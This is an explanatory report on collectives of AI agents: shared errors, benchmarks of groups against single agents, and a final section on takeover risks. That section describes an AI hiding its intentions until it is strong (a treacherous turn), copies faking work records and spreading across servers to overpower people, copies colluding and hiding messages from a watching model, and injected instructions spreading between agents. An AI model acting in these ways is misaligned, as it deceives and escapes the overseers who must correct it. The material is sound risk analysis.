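Researchers have measured shared errors mostly between different models, and copies of one model should make the same errors at least as often. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and of 71 models to another 14,042. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time in the larger group and 60 percent in the smaller. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 13 percent and 33 percent of the time.

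Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers allowed for company, design and size. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time, although no public statement connects them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that includes the probabilities models give to each answer.

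If this trend continues, combining the best models from several companies will add less and less variety. But some of the agreement may come from the questions. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so students probably also agree on wrong answers more often than chance. A mistake in the answer key would also cause accurate models to be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. These effects matter more for accurate models, because most of the questions they still miss are hard or faulty.

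*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. If 37 people guessed at random among ten options, they would all miss the same 240 or so questions, about 2 percent. But the models know far more than random guessers, so if their errors were independent, there would probably be almost no questions that they all missed. On one of the 160, all 37 models chose the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 of them did.

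Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of them were no doubt poor candidates whom any competent recruiter would reject. Still, the 20 firms with different models behaved much more like a few independent firms than like 20.

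Shared errors also limit how well models can check one another. When Kim, Garg and colleagues had one model grade others, it overrated the models that were less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too. A collective whose members review each other's work will let through the mistakes they share. This matters less for proofs in Lean or programs with good tests, where the check doesn't depend on another model's judgment.

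### Whether instructions can make copies differ

Open-ended tasks, such as writing or proposing research ideas, have no answer key, so researchers measure how similar the responses are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that language models give strikingly similar responses, both within and across models. In its main example, models were asked to write a metaphor about time, and their responses supposedly fell into just two clusters. The paper warned of a long-term threat to human creativity and concluded that developers would have to change how they train models, because changing how people use them wouldn't be enough.

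Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* When they labeled each metaphor by what it compared time to, they found more variety than two clusters. They also objected to using the similarity of responses to unrelated prompts as the baseline, because answers to the same request will be more alike than answers to different ones. Two essays about Paris, for example, will both mention the Seine. With a fairer comparison, much of the measured sameness disappeared, though some remained. Changing the prompt also reliably made responses more diverse. They don't claim to have settled whether the hivemind is real.

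Earlier work was less encouraging about prompts. As Kim, Garg and colleagues describe it, Wu and colleagues found in 2024 that programs written by a language model varied less than the programs it had learned from, and that neither changing the prompt nor making the sampling more random solved this. Programs from models trained on human preferences varied even less. Both results may be right, since they concern different models, tasks and kinds of prompt.

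Neither settles the question for a collective, because more varied responses aren't necessarily more useful. A thousand copies could each word the same mistaken argument differently and score well on a measure of diversity. Variety helps a search only if it includes an approach that works and that the model wouldn't otherwise have tried.

### An experiment that would settle it

Genewein and colleagues call it an open question how much group intelligence a collective of copies of one model can gain, even if the copies start with different prompts and contexts. Researchers could answer much of this question with current models and a large computing budget.

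Researchers looking for a model's blind spots would begin with problems whose answers a program can check and that weren't in the model's training data. They would run the model on each problem thousands of times with the same instructions, changing only the random draws. After 3,000 failures in a row, they could be 95 percent confident that the model's chance of success on that problem was below 0.1 percent. The problems it never solved would be its likely blind spots.

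They would then try each of those problems again with several kinds of group, using the same number of tokens for each group. One group would be another set of identical copies, to identify problems that were merely very hard. Others would be copies with different instructions, with memories of different projects, or with further training in different fields. The last would mix models of similar ability from several developers. If different instructions were enough to solve many of the problems, the shared parameters would be a minor handicap. If only the mixture of developers' models solved them, a company that wanted a diverse collective would need more than copies of its own model.

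A separate set of questions would test judgment. These should ask for quantities, such as next month's rainfall in a given city, rather than yes-or-no events, because the formula suits quantities better and the errors are easier to interpret. The researchers could measure r within each kind of group and calculate how many independent judges the group was equivalent to. They would need to measure any constant bias separately.

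All of these groups work separately. Letting some exchange messages on the same token budget would show whether communication achieves anything that more attempts don't.

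## What groups of AI agents have achieved

A group of AI agents may outperform a single agent only because it does more computation. Ten agents can use ten times as many tokens as one agent, which might have done equally well with that many tokens. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proposes comparing a group with the best single agent that uses the same total number of tokens, including those used for messages. A 1,000-token message uses about 2,000 tokens, because one agent writes it and another reads it. Developers rarely publish such equal-token comparisons for their own products. Researchers who have tried to make them mostly found that groups do little better than the single agent, or worse, except on tasks that are easy to divide.

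### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how the company's chatbot, Claude, researches a question. A lead agent plans the work, gives parts of it to subagents that search at the same time, and combines what they find. In an internal test, a group led by Claude Opus 4, with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, did 90.2 percent better than Opus 4 alone. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 stock index. The group found them by dividing up the search, but the single agent failed after searching step by step.

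The group also used far more tokens. Anthropic's groups typically use nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, or about 15 times as many as a chat, compared with about four times for a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80 percent of the differences in performance. Anthropic concluded that groups work mainly because they "help spend enough tokens to solve the problem".

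These are the developer's own figures, and Anthropic didn't report how a single agent would do with four times the tokens. It might not have been able to use them. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and Anthropic's lead agent lost anything beyond 200,000 tokens. Each subagent has its own window, so a group can read more than fits in one agent's window. This helps on tasks that need a lot of reading, though a single agent that takes notes and continues from them in a new window could get some of the same benefit.

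Anthropic also found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did, and that most programming work had too few independent parts to suit a group. Delegation caused problems in early versions of its system, which created 50 subagents for simple questions. After a vague request to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

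### One agent with the same tokens

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared one agent with five kinds of group on questions that required chaining several facts together. The single agent and each group got the same number of thinking tokens, not counting the question and the final answer. Some groups divided the question into steps, some debated, and in others the agents answered separately and a judge chose an answer.

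With 100 thinking tokens, debating groups averaged 37 percent and the single agent 29 percent. With 500, the single agent averaged 39 percent and the debating groups 38 percent. At every budget above the smallest, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best.

Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem from information theory called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that agents write about C. Then

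I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Somebody who has C could write the messages and then do whatever their readers would have done with them, so having C is always at least as good as having M.

The theorem assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of all the information it has. Real models overlook things in long or cluttered texts, and Tran and Kiela expect groups to become competitive in those cases. The theorem also doesn't account for the effort of reasoning. By its measure, the axioms of geometry already contain every proof in geometry, although people needed centuries to find them. The theorem shows that passing messages adds no information, but a group might still find a proof that one agent would miss.

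### Which tasks gain from a group

The most systematic comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), tested one agent and four kinds of group on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent group, up to four agents worked separately and the system joined their answers without comparing them. A centralized group had an orchestrator that directed the other agents. In a decentralized group, every agent could message every other, and a hybrid group had both an orchestrator and some direct messages. The table shows how much the best and worst kinds of group changed the success rate relative to one agent.

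| Task | One agent succeeds | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% (centralized) | +57% (independent) |
| Web browsing | 32% | +9% (decentralized) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% (decentralized) | −11% (independent) |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

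On the sixth benchmark, which tests command-line tasks, independent groups gained 2 percent and centralized groups lost 19 percent. Across all six, groups did 0.3 percent worse on average, but results varied widely. In financial analysis, separate agents could study news, company filings and operations and then pool their findings. Making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps that depend on one another, and the groups created unnecessary work to divide among their agents. One agent researched a recipe that any of them could look up instantly, another checked an inventory that all of them could see, and a third did the only necessary job.

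Kim, Gu and colleagues say they matched computation by giving groups and single agents the same maximum total number of steps. But they report that groups used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent, with centralized groups using nearly four times as many. Extra tokens may account for some of the 81 percent gain in financial analysis. The losses are more convincing because the groups did worse despite using more tokens.

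One analysis of the tokens in agents' records estimated that independent groups amplify errors about 17-fold and centralized groups about fourfold. The groups' actual failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's, so the estimate mostly reflects wasted work.

Their rule of thumb is that adding agents helps when a single agent succeeds less than about 45 percent of the time and hurts when it succeeds more often. If the rule holds, better models gain less from working in groups on any given task, but they could still gain on harder tasks that a single agent usually fails.

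In October 2026, Yang and Shi tested the rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company (*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*). Their group had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database and an agent that advised on company policy, all running on the same model. They compared the group with a single agent in about 7,950 conversations using six models, and capped each conversation's tokens at a level based on the single agent's use. The group's success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average. The group lost 12 of the 13 comparisons that passed the researchers' checks and tied the other. In the two cases where the rule predicted a gain, the group's success rate was 13 and 22 points lower. With no cap, the group at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

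Yang and Shi disclose that this group's orchestrator planned without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and that its database agent, when ordered to change records, followed the order exactly only about a quarter of the time. The researchers built a fix but didn't rerun the full experiment with it, so a better-designed group might have lost by less. In the tied case, the group gained 10 points when a different model played the customer, which shows how much such results depend on details of the test. Yang and Shi also point out that the statistical link behind the 45 percent rule disappears when Kim, Gu and colleagues correct for related measurements.

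### Agents as teammates

Programming is a harder test of cooperation, because one agent's changes can break another's. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks built from 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents must each add a different feature to the same program. The features are compatible but usually require changes to overlapping code. Each agent works in its own copy of the program and can message its partner at any time. The researchers then merge the changes and test both features.

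When two agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 each built one of two software features, they succeeded about 25 percent of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both. Each agent could take up to 100 actions, so the pairs probably didn't fail for lack of computation. They spent as much as 20 percent of their steps on messages, which made their changes less likely to conflict but didn't improve the success rate. In one case, the agents agreed about which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use.

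Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures to find their causes. In 42 percent, one agent had explained what it was doing and the other proceeded as if the first weren't doing it. In 32 percent, an agent didn't do what it had promised. In the remaining 26 percent, the agents communicated badly, for example by leaving a question unanswered.

In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30 percent with four. Some decline is unavoidable if each extra agent brings another feature that has to work. If agents fail independently, a 68.6 percent success rate for two means each succeeds about 83 percent of the time, so four would all succeed about 47 percent of the time. The actual rate for four was much lower, which suggests that cooperation itself got worse as the group grew.

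Khatua and colleagues contrast their result with human teams, which they say usually get more done when they add members, but they didn't give the tasks to any people. The agents couldn't see each other's code until the merge, and human programmers would also struggle under that condition.

Groups can also fail to use their best member's expertise. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams of language models did 6.3 to 41.1 percent worse than their expert, even when told who the expert was. The members compromised between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams compromised more. But compromising also made it harder for a hostile member to mislead the team.

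Larger groups also cost more to run. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured token use in groups of agents that develop web applications. Tokens per agent fell as groups grew to about eight agents, then rose because coordination used more tokens than the division of labor saved.

### An agent society that doesn't reply

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents with more than two million members, none of them required to cooperate. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) posted 2,158 questions there from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. About 98.4 percent of the questions got no reply. At least one reply was correct for 0.19 percent of the questions, and the discussion as a whole reached the right answer for 0.14 percent. Many of Moltbook's agents run on GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered 7.0 percent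 and 15.7 percent of the questions correctly when working alone.

Even on the 35 questions that got replies, the discussions produced only three correct answers, while GPT-5.2 got five right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got seven. Most comments were superficial or irrelevant. Some offered praise or expressed interest without addressing the problem.

On easier tasks, the agents seemed able to help but mostly didn't try. Li and colleagues posted 103 simple arithmetic problems and put the necessary facts in comments from different accounts. Other agents replied to only ten of the problems, but 11 of the 12 replies that attempted an answer were right. The researchers also started 50 threads asking agents to continue a count, and 35 got no response.

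Moltbook is strong evidence that a collective intelligence doesn't appear just because many capable agents can talk to one another. It is much weaker evidence about a centralized collective, whose owner can tell every copy what to work on, or about a market that pays agents for answers. Agents with a shared task can be far more active. For example, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

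### Large deployments

Companies run much larger groups of agents on real work than most researchers can afford to test. In July 2026 AI agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The port took 11 days, and one engineer supervised about 50 automated workflows. Genewein and colleagues put the program at 500,000 lines, citing an account by Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner. These are a developer's own claims, and Anthropic, which owns Bun, sells agents for this kind of work.

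Porting a program suits a group of agents unusually well because the old program shows what each part of the new one should do, agents can translate many files separately, and existing tests catch many mistakes. If a line of code takes ten tokens, the whole program is 5 million tokens, which one agent writing 30 tokens a second would produce in about two days. Most of the 11 days the port took probably went on compiling, testing and correcting the code. One agent with the same number of tokens might also have finished, perhaps months later, but there is no published comparison. The port is impressive evidence that agents can save time on a large job that divides well, but it only weakly supports the claim that a group can do what one agent could not.

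Research is harder to divide among agents. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once, but it found no sustained doubling of its research pace. There were perhaps three times as many agents as staff at the leading AI developers combined, so the pace should have far more than doubled if each agent had contributed as much as a human researcher. Amdahl's law would explain the shortfall if much of the work has to wait for experiments or human decisions. Many of the agents may also have been doing routine work, or work that nobody would otherwise have paid for. Both findings come from Anthropic, but the one about pace is more credible because a company that sells AI agents has little reason to understate what they achieve.

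Any of the port's workflows could probably have translated any of its files, which fits the view of Genewein and colleagues that today's groups of agents gain mostly from working in parallel, not from specialization. They think the difference matters for how far a collective could improve itself. Specialization frees resources that can support more members and narrower specialties, which free more resources in turn. They note that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food. They are unsure whether AI collectives will come to depend on specialization as human societies do.

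### Training agents to cooperate

People designed the roles in most of these groups. Anthropic's instructions for its research system, for example, specified a subagent for citations and stated how many subagents to create. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that this won't last. It compares such instructions to "let's think step by step", a phrase users once added to their requests to make models reason better, which became unnecessary when developers trained models to reason. Epoch AI similarly expects developers to train copies to divide up work, share what they learn and avoid interfering with one another. The agents would then decide how many helpers they need, since they know more about the task than whoever wrote the instructions.

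Epoch AI acknowledges that groups of agents are expensive and help most on tasks whose parts need little shared context. It believes that most economically relevant tasks are of this kind, but nobody has measured what share of tasks are.

Developers have started to train models to coordinate groups of agents. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2.5 to act as an orchestrator that can create up to 100 subagents. Moonshot rewarded the model mainly for good results. It also gave smaller rewards for working in parallel and finishing subtasks, and phased these out during training. Another measure was meant to distinguish real parallel progress from steps that only made the group look busy. The next version, K2.6, can use up to 300 subagents. These are the company's own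 claims, and it hasn't published the full method, so other researchers would find it hard to reproduce the results.

Other research focuses on the orchestrator, the agent that directs the rest of the group. *E³-Orch* (2026) trains only the orchestrator, leaves the other agents unchanged, and rewards good results, low costs and complete plans. *SwarmBench* (2026) tests how well models act as orchestrators that choose each subagent's role, tools and underlying model during the task.

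*Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (October 2026) describes a group with no orchestrator, whose agents bid for the next turn. To check whether the right agent won, the researchers return the group to the same point, let the runner-up act instead, and compare the outcomes. They then train the agents to favor whichever bid led to the better outcome. Agents trained this way should learn when to act and when to leave the turn to another agent, which the agents on Moltbook and in *CooperBench* did badly.

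Epoch AI's forecast about what developers would do has therefore held up well. It is harder to say how much the training helps. A fair test would train the same model equally thoroughly to work alone, then compare it with the trained group at the same token budget. Without the solo training, the group could win just because it had more practice at the task.

*CooperBench* gives some reason to expect that training will help. In a few successful runs, agents without special training divided up the roles, agreed on the exact lines of code each would edit, or offered their partner a choice between complete plans. Training could make these habits more common. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, the changes conflicted 29.4 percent of the time, versus 51.5 percent otherwise. Yang and Shi's group got poor results with hand-written roles, which fits Epoch AI's view that such roles are a weak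 way to organize agents.

### Exceeding the best member

Li and colleagues count a group as collectively intelligent if it does better than its best member alone. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), a team of five small models met this standard at Fermi estimation, which means making a rough numerical estimate from limited information, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in these estimates. On tasks where one member with the right answer is enough, mixed teams did better than their average member but not their strongest.

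Beating one member's single attempt is an easy standard, because the group uses more tokens. Suppose the best single agent solves more of a set of hard problems as its token budget rises, but levels off at 40 percent, even with ten times as many tokens. A group that reaches 40 percent sooner has saved time, and one that reaches it with fewer tokens has used computation more efficiently. A group that solves 60 percent has solved more than any member could alone, even with a larger budget.

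The outcome also depends on what the single agent may do. If it can use only one context window, a group may beat it just by reading more. If it can take notes, clear its window, change its instructions and try again, it can do in sequence much of what a group of copies does in parallel. The strictest test would therefore allow the single agent all of this, let it run until more tokens stopped helping, and then check whether the group could solve any of the remaining problems. None of the groups described here has passed a test like that.

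## How the dangers of one system and of many differ

Groups of AI agents have rarely beaten a single agent that uses the same number of tokens, but a collective could be dangerous even if it were no more capable than a single agent. It would only need to be stronger than the people who wanted to stop it, or so important to the economy that stopping it would do too much harm. A unified superintelligence, a centralized collective and a decentralized collective could each cause a catastrophe in a different way.

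| | Unified superintelligence | Centralized collective | Decentralized collective |
|---|---|---|---|
| How might it arise unnoticed? | It behaves well in tests until it is strong enough to stop cooperating | Its owner tests one copy, then runs a million together | Agents from many makers connect gradually, and nobody watches the whole |
| Could it gain decisive power? | Yes, if it improves faster than rivals can follow | Yes, if the copies act together and have enough computers | Only if its members ally, but people could lose control without any member gaining it |
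| How do failures spread? | One flaw affects everything it does | One flaw can affect every copy at once | Errors pass between agents, and agents running on the same model fail together |
| Can people correct errors? | Probably not once it can resist | Yes, by replacing the model everywhere, unless the copies resist | One agent is easy to replace, but nobody can change the whole |
| Who could misuse it? | Whoever controls it, if anyone does | Its owner, a few insiders or a thief | Many people, each with a little of the power |

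### One power at the top

Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. A project or AI system with that advantage could set up a singleton, and nobody could then overrule the singleton if its goals were bad for people.

A project's chance of getting this far ahead depends on its lead over the next project and on how fast AI improves in the meantime. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows tenfold a year, which would make a six-month lead a roughly threefold advantage. If the leader's AI systems raised its growth to a thousandfold a year, the same lead would be a roughly 32-fold advantage.

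The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union and didn't use its monopoly to take over the world. Bostrom thought an AI system in that position would be less likely to hold back than human leaders, who are unsure how such an attempt would end and need the cooperation of subordinates who may refuse.

A dangerous system might also look safe. Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise shut it down, and turns on them once it is strong enough to win. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that human ability doesn't limit how capable such a system can become, just as a Go program can keep improving after it has nothing more to learn from human players. He also saw no reason to expect AI to improve slowly enough for people to react.

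### Local or shared growth

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether one project could pull far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky thought it could. Once an AI system was good enough at AI research to improve itself, each improvement would help it find the next, and it might go from below human level to far above it within weeks. He thought rivals couldn't keep up by pooling their work, because what one system had learned wouldn't fit into another with a different design.

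Hanson also expected enormous growth, but he thought it would be spread across an economy. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Another jump of that size could cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. But no firm took over the world during the Industrial Revolution, because others copied each firm's inventions or bought its goods. Hanson thought intelligence consisted mostly of many small pieces of knowledge, which a whole economy would produce faster than any one project.

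Since then, several companies have developed comparable leading models and learned from one another's published methods, as Hanson would have expected. But general models have beaten systems assembled from specialized parts, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view. Their main disagreement remains open because AI systems haven't yet taken over their own development.

Yudkowsky uses "local" to describe growth inside one project, so a million cooperating copies in one company's datacenter would be as local as a single mind. If he is right, a centralized collective could also gain a decisive advantage.

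### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems wouldn't need to be smarter than people to overpower them. He considered human-level systems, meaning ones that could do any job a person can do remotely from a computer, perhaps as well as highly paid scientists and engineers. He assumed that training the first such system would take 10³⁰ operations and running a copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years, which is enough for several hundred million copies to work for a year each. That many copies would equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. They could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each.

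Karnofsky compared this to a huge, growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilization over the internet. People could unplug the servers, but he thought the AI copies could prevent this by recruiting human allies to rent property for them, or by faking their work records while using a company's computers for their own purposes. They would probably wait until they could win, so people might see only scattered warning signs. Limiting the number of copies wouldn't remove the danger, because one copy that broke into enough servers could multiply. Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, summarize his concern as an AI "population explosion".

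His estimate of the first population is probably too high. He assumed a training run 2,000 times the size of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, whose hardware could run about 2.9 million copies. If human-level AI takes less training than he assumed, it will start with fewer copies. This weakens the argument only for a while, since the number of copies could grow quickly.

### Whether the copies would act together

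The argument also depends on the copies cooperating against people. Karnofsky stated this as a premise, asking readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people kept building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and left the explanation for later. But AI systems that don't share our goals may not share one another's either, and one system could benefit by reporting the others' plans.

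*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "collusion" to mean unwanted cooperation among AI systems. Collusion may be unusually easy for copies of one model. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A player facing its own copy could reason that the copy will choose as it does, and so cooperate without communicating.

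Copies may also be good at hiding messages. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which one model hid a message in innocent-looking text for another to decode, while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 18 percent, while the much older GPT-2 couldn't do it at all. The success rate rose when the two models shared background knowledge that the watcher lacked. Copies share everything they learned in training, although a watcher that is also a copy would know it too.

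Similarity between the systems matters most when a conspiracy is large. Suppose that each of 10,000 members has a 0.1 percent chance of reporting the plot. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is about one in 22,000. If they all make the same choice, it is 99.9 percent. A large conspiracy among different minds is therefore likely to be exposed, while one among near-identical copies might be no more likely to be exposed than a plot by a single mind.

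Agents have a mixed record of cooperating. Those on Moltbook mostly ignored one another, and pairs of programming agents broke their promises to each other. But hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together. These agents had the same developer, so the attack supports the premise for a centralized collective but is little evidence of whether AI systems from rival companies would ally. Karnofsky's argument is therefore much stronger for a million copies of one model than for every AI system in the world.

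### Harm that nobody directs

In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how AI systems could destroy humanity without conspiring with one another. In one story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, software learns to do managers' jobs, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The automated companies trade increasingly with one another, in digital currencies that leave regulators no useful records. They also sell people many cheap goods, so nobody can show a court that they do harm. By the time people realize that the companies aren't working for them, people are too dependent on the companies to stop them. Production eventually uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

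Critch then varied who does what in the scenario. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers, and in another, banks automate instead of being bypassed. The ending stays the same because competition drives every version. He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process" and gives the everyday example of a group walking to a restaurant. If someone stops to look in a window, the others keep going, and the straggler catches up. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than persuading one member. He therefore proposed both giving AI systems strong preferences against harming people and reducing the competitive pressure.

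Programs that are each reasonable alone can produce a bad result together, as happened on a small scale on Amazon in 2011. One seller's program kept its price for a biology textbook slightly below a rival's, while the rival's program set its price about 27 percent above the first seller's. Together, the two rules raised the price to about $24 million.

Critics doubted that this could end in extinction if each company's AI system served its owners. They argued that if the owners were running out of oxygen, their company would work to supply it. Critch replied that the systems could be well aligned at first and become less so with their boards' consent. Each board would find that regular reviews slowed its company down and would tell its AI manager to go ahead without them, while wishing that the other boards would stop doing the same.

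Who is right depends on how much serving people slows a company's growth. Suppose that a ruthless company doubles in size every year and a considerate one grows by 99 percent because it spends a little on people's needs. After ten years, the ruthless one is only about 5 percent larger. But if human reviews cut the considerate company's growth to 50 percent a year, the ruthless one ends up about 18 times larger. Competition may therefore leave companies room to provide for people but no time to consult them. People could then be well fed but have no say in decisions, and they would be safe only as long as the automated companies kept choosing to feed them.

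Some groups may behave as though they had a shared goal, even if their members don't share one. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) treats a group as one agent when we can predict its behavior by assuming that it pursues a goal. Its example is a common machine learning design with two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses actions that the critic will rate highly, and the critic tries to predict rewards accurately. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but together they act as if they did. A group of AI systems could acquire a goal in the same way, and testing each member separately wouldn't reveal it.

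### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of interacting agents by the agents' goals. Agents miscoordinate when they have the same goal but fail to cooperate, and they are in conflict when different goals prevent cooperation that would benefit them all.

Miscoordination can happen inside a centralized collective. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment in which two models had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. Researchers had trained one on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with two of 40 for models without this training. Specializing copies to make them more varied can therefore also make them coordinate badly.

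AI systems come into conflict only if they have different goals, which usually means they have different owners. Piatti and colleagues ran simulations in which language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture and the right to pollute. Even the best models kept the resource from collapsing only 54 percent of the time, because when one agent took more, the others often did too. Rivera and colleagues had models run eight simulated countries that started on neutral terms. All five models they tested escalated in some way, although peaceful options were available.

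The best evidence of collusion comes from simpler programs in a real market. Many German petrol stations began adopting pricing algorithms in 2017. Where two stations competed, Assad and colleagues found that profit margins rose 28 percent if both used such software and not at all if only one did. If the software had simply set better prices, a lone adopter should have gained too, so the programs had probably learned not to undercut each other. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Bisconti and colleagues, who note that collusion can emerge even when every agent follows its own rules.

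Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion may get worse, since more capable agents are better at pursuing whatever their incentives reward.

### Failing everywhere at once

Copies of one model have the same weaknesses. Suppose an input causes a failure 1 percent of the time. Among 1,000 independent systems that receive it, about ten will fail, and the rest can take over their work. If the 1,000 are copies that always respond alike, there is a 1 percent chance that they will all fail together. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but a hospital network or power grid that can survive ten failures might not survive 1,000 at once.

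AI agents that use the same model can fail together even if they have different owners. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers belonging to airlines, banks and hospitals around the world. AI agents could fail less visibly, because they might all give the same wrong answer and keep working. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that a person overseeing them could mistake the matching answers for a sign that several agents had checked the work and agreed.

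Failures can also spread through messages. Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million agents and showed that a single doctored image could pass harmful instructions from one agent to the next. If the number of affected agents doubles at each step, the instructions reach a million agents in about 20 steps. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports a smaller test in which a model rewrote news articles eight times, and the share of factual questions that a model could answer from them fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent. This happened without an attack, because each rewrite lost some information and the next one worked from that version.

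When something goes wrong in a large network, people may not be able to tell whose agent caused it. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands". The owner of a centralized collective is easy to identify.

### Whether many systems check one another

The Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI system or agent takes over the world. *The Polarity Problem* argues that scenarios with several powerful, power-seeking systems tend to be safer than those with one. Each system would lose if another took over, so each would have a reason to watch the others and expose their plans. People would also have other systems to turn to when one failed.

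Karnofsky considered this "balance of power" objection and answered that such a balance doesn't help if the AI systems would rather deal with one another than with people. The outcome would then depend on the total strength of AI compared with people. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Britain and France were rivals and still divided much of Africa between them. But their rivalry also helped Siam stay independent as a buffer between their colonies. Weaker parties can benefit from a rivalry when both rivals need something from them. People would have this leverage over AI systems as long as they controlled the chips, the factories or the law.

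Systems can also cause harm by competing, without any alliance. Critch cites work on AI companies that "race to the bottom" because any company that keeps its safety standards falls behind, though he adds that races to the top have happened too. To protect people from both racing and collusion, the systems would have to compete at catching one another's misconduct while cooperating to keep safety standards that slow them all down. Markets don't reliably produce this combination without law. The argument that having many systems protects people is therefore strong for a takeover by one power but weak for the gradual loss of control Critch describes.

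### Minds, owners and models

Most of the political dangers depend on how many owners the AI systems have. A single owner could dominate the world. Bales mentions in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that a group of people might use AI systems to seize power for themselves. A coup normally needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse. An owner with the millions of copies that Amodei describes could need far fewer people, whether the copies were separate minds or parts of one. With many owners, a coup is less likely, but races between owners, conflict and lost accountability are more likely.

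When many small owners each run their own systems, criminals also have more systems to choose from. Jones and colleagues showed in 2024 that someone can misuse a combination of two models that are each fairly safe. A capable model that refuses harmful requests does the difficult but innocent parts of a job, and a weak model that refuses nothing does the rest.

A collective of AI systems has to communicate to coordinate, so its members can miscoordinate, and their messages may leave a trace of their plans. A single system has neither problem because it has no other systems to coordinate with.

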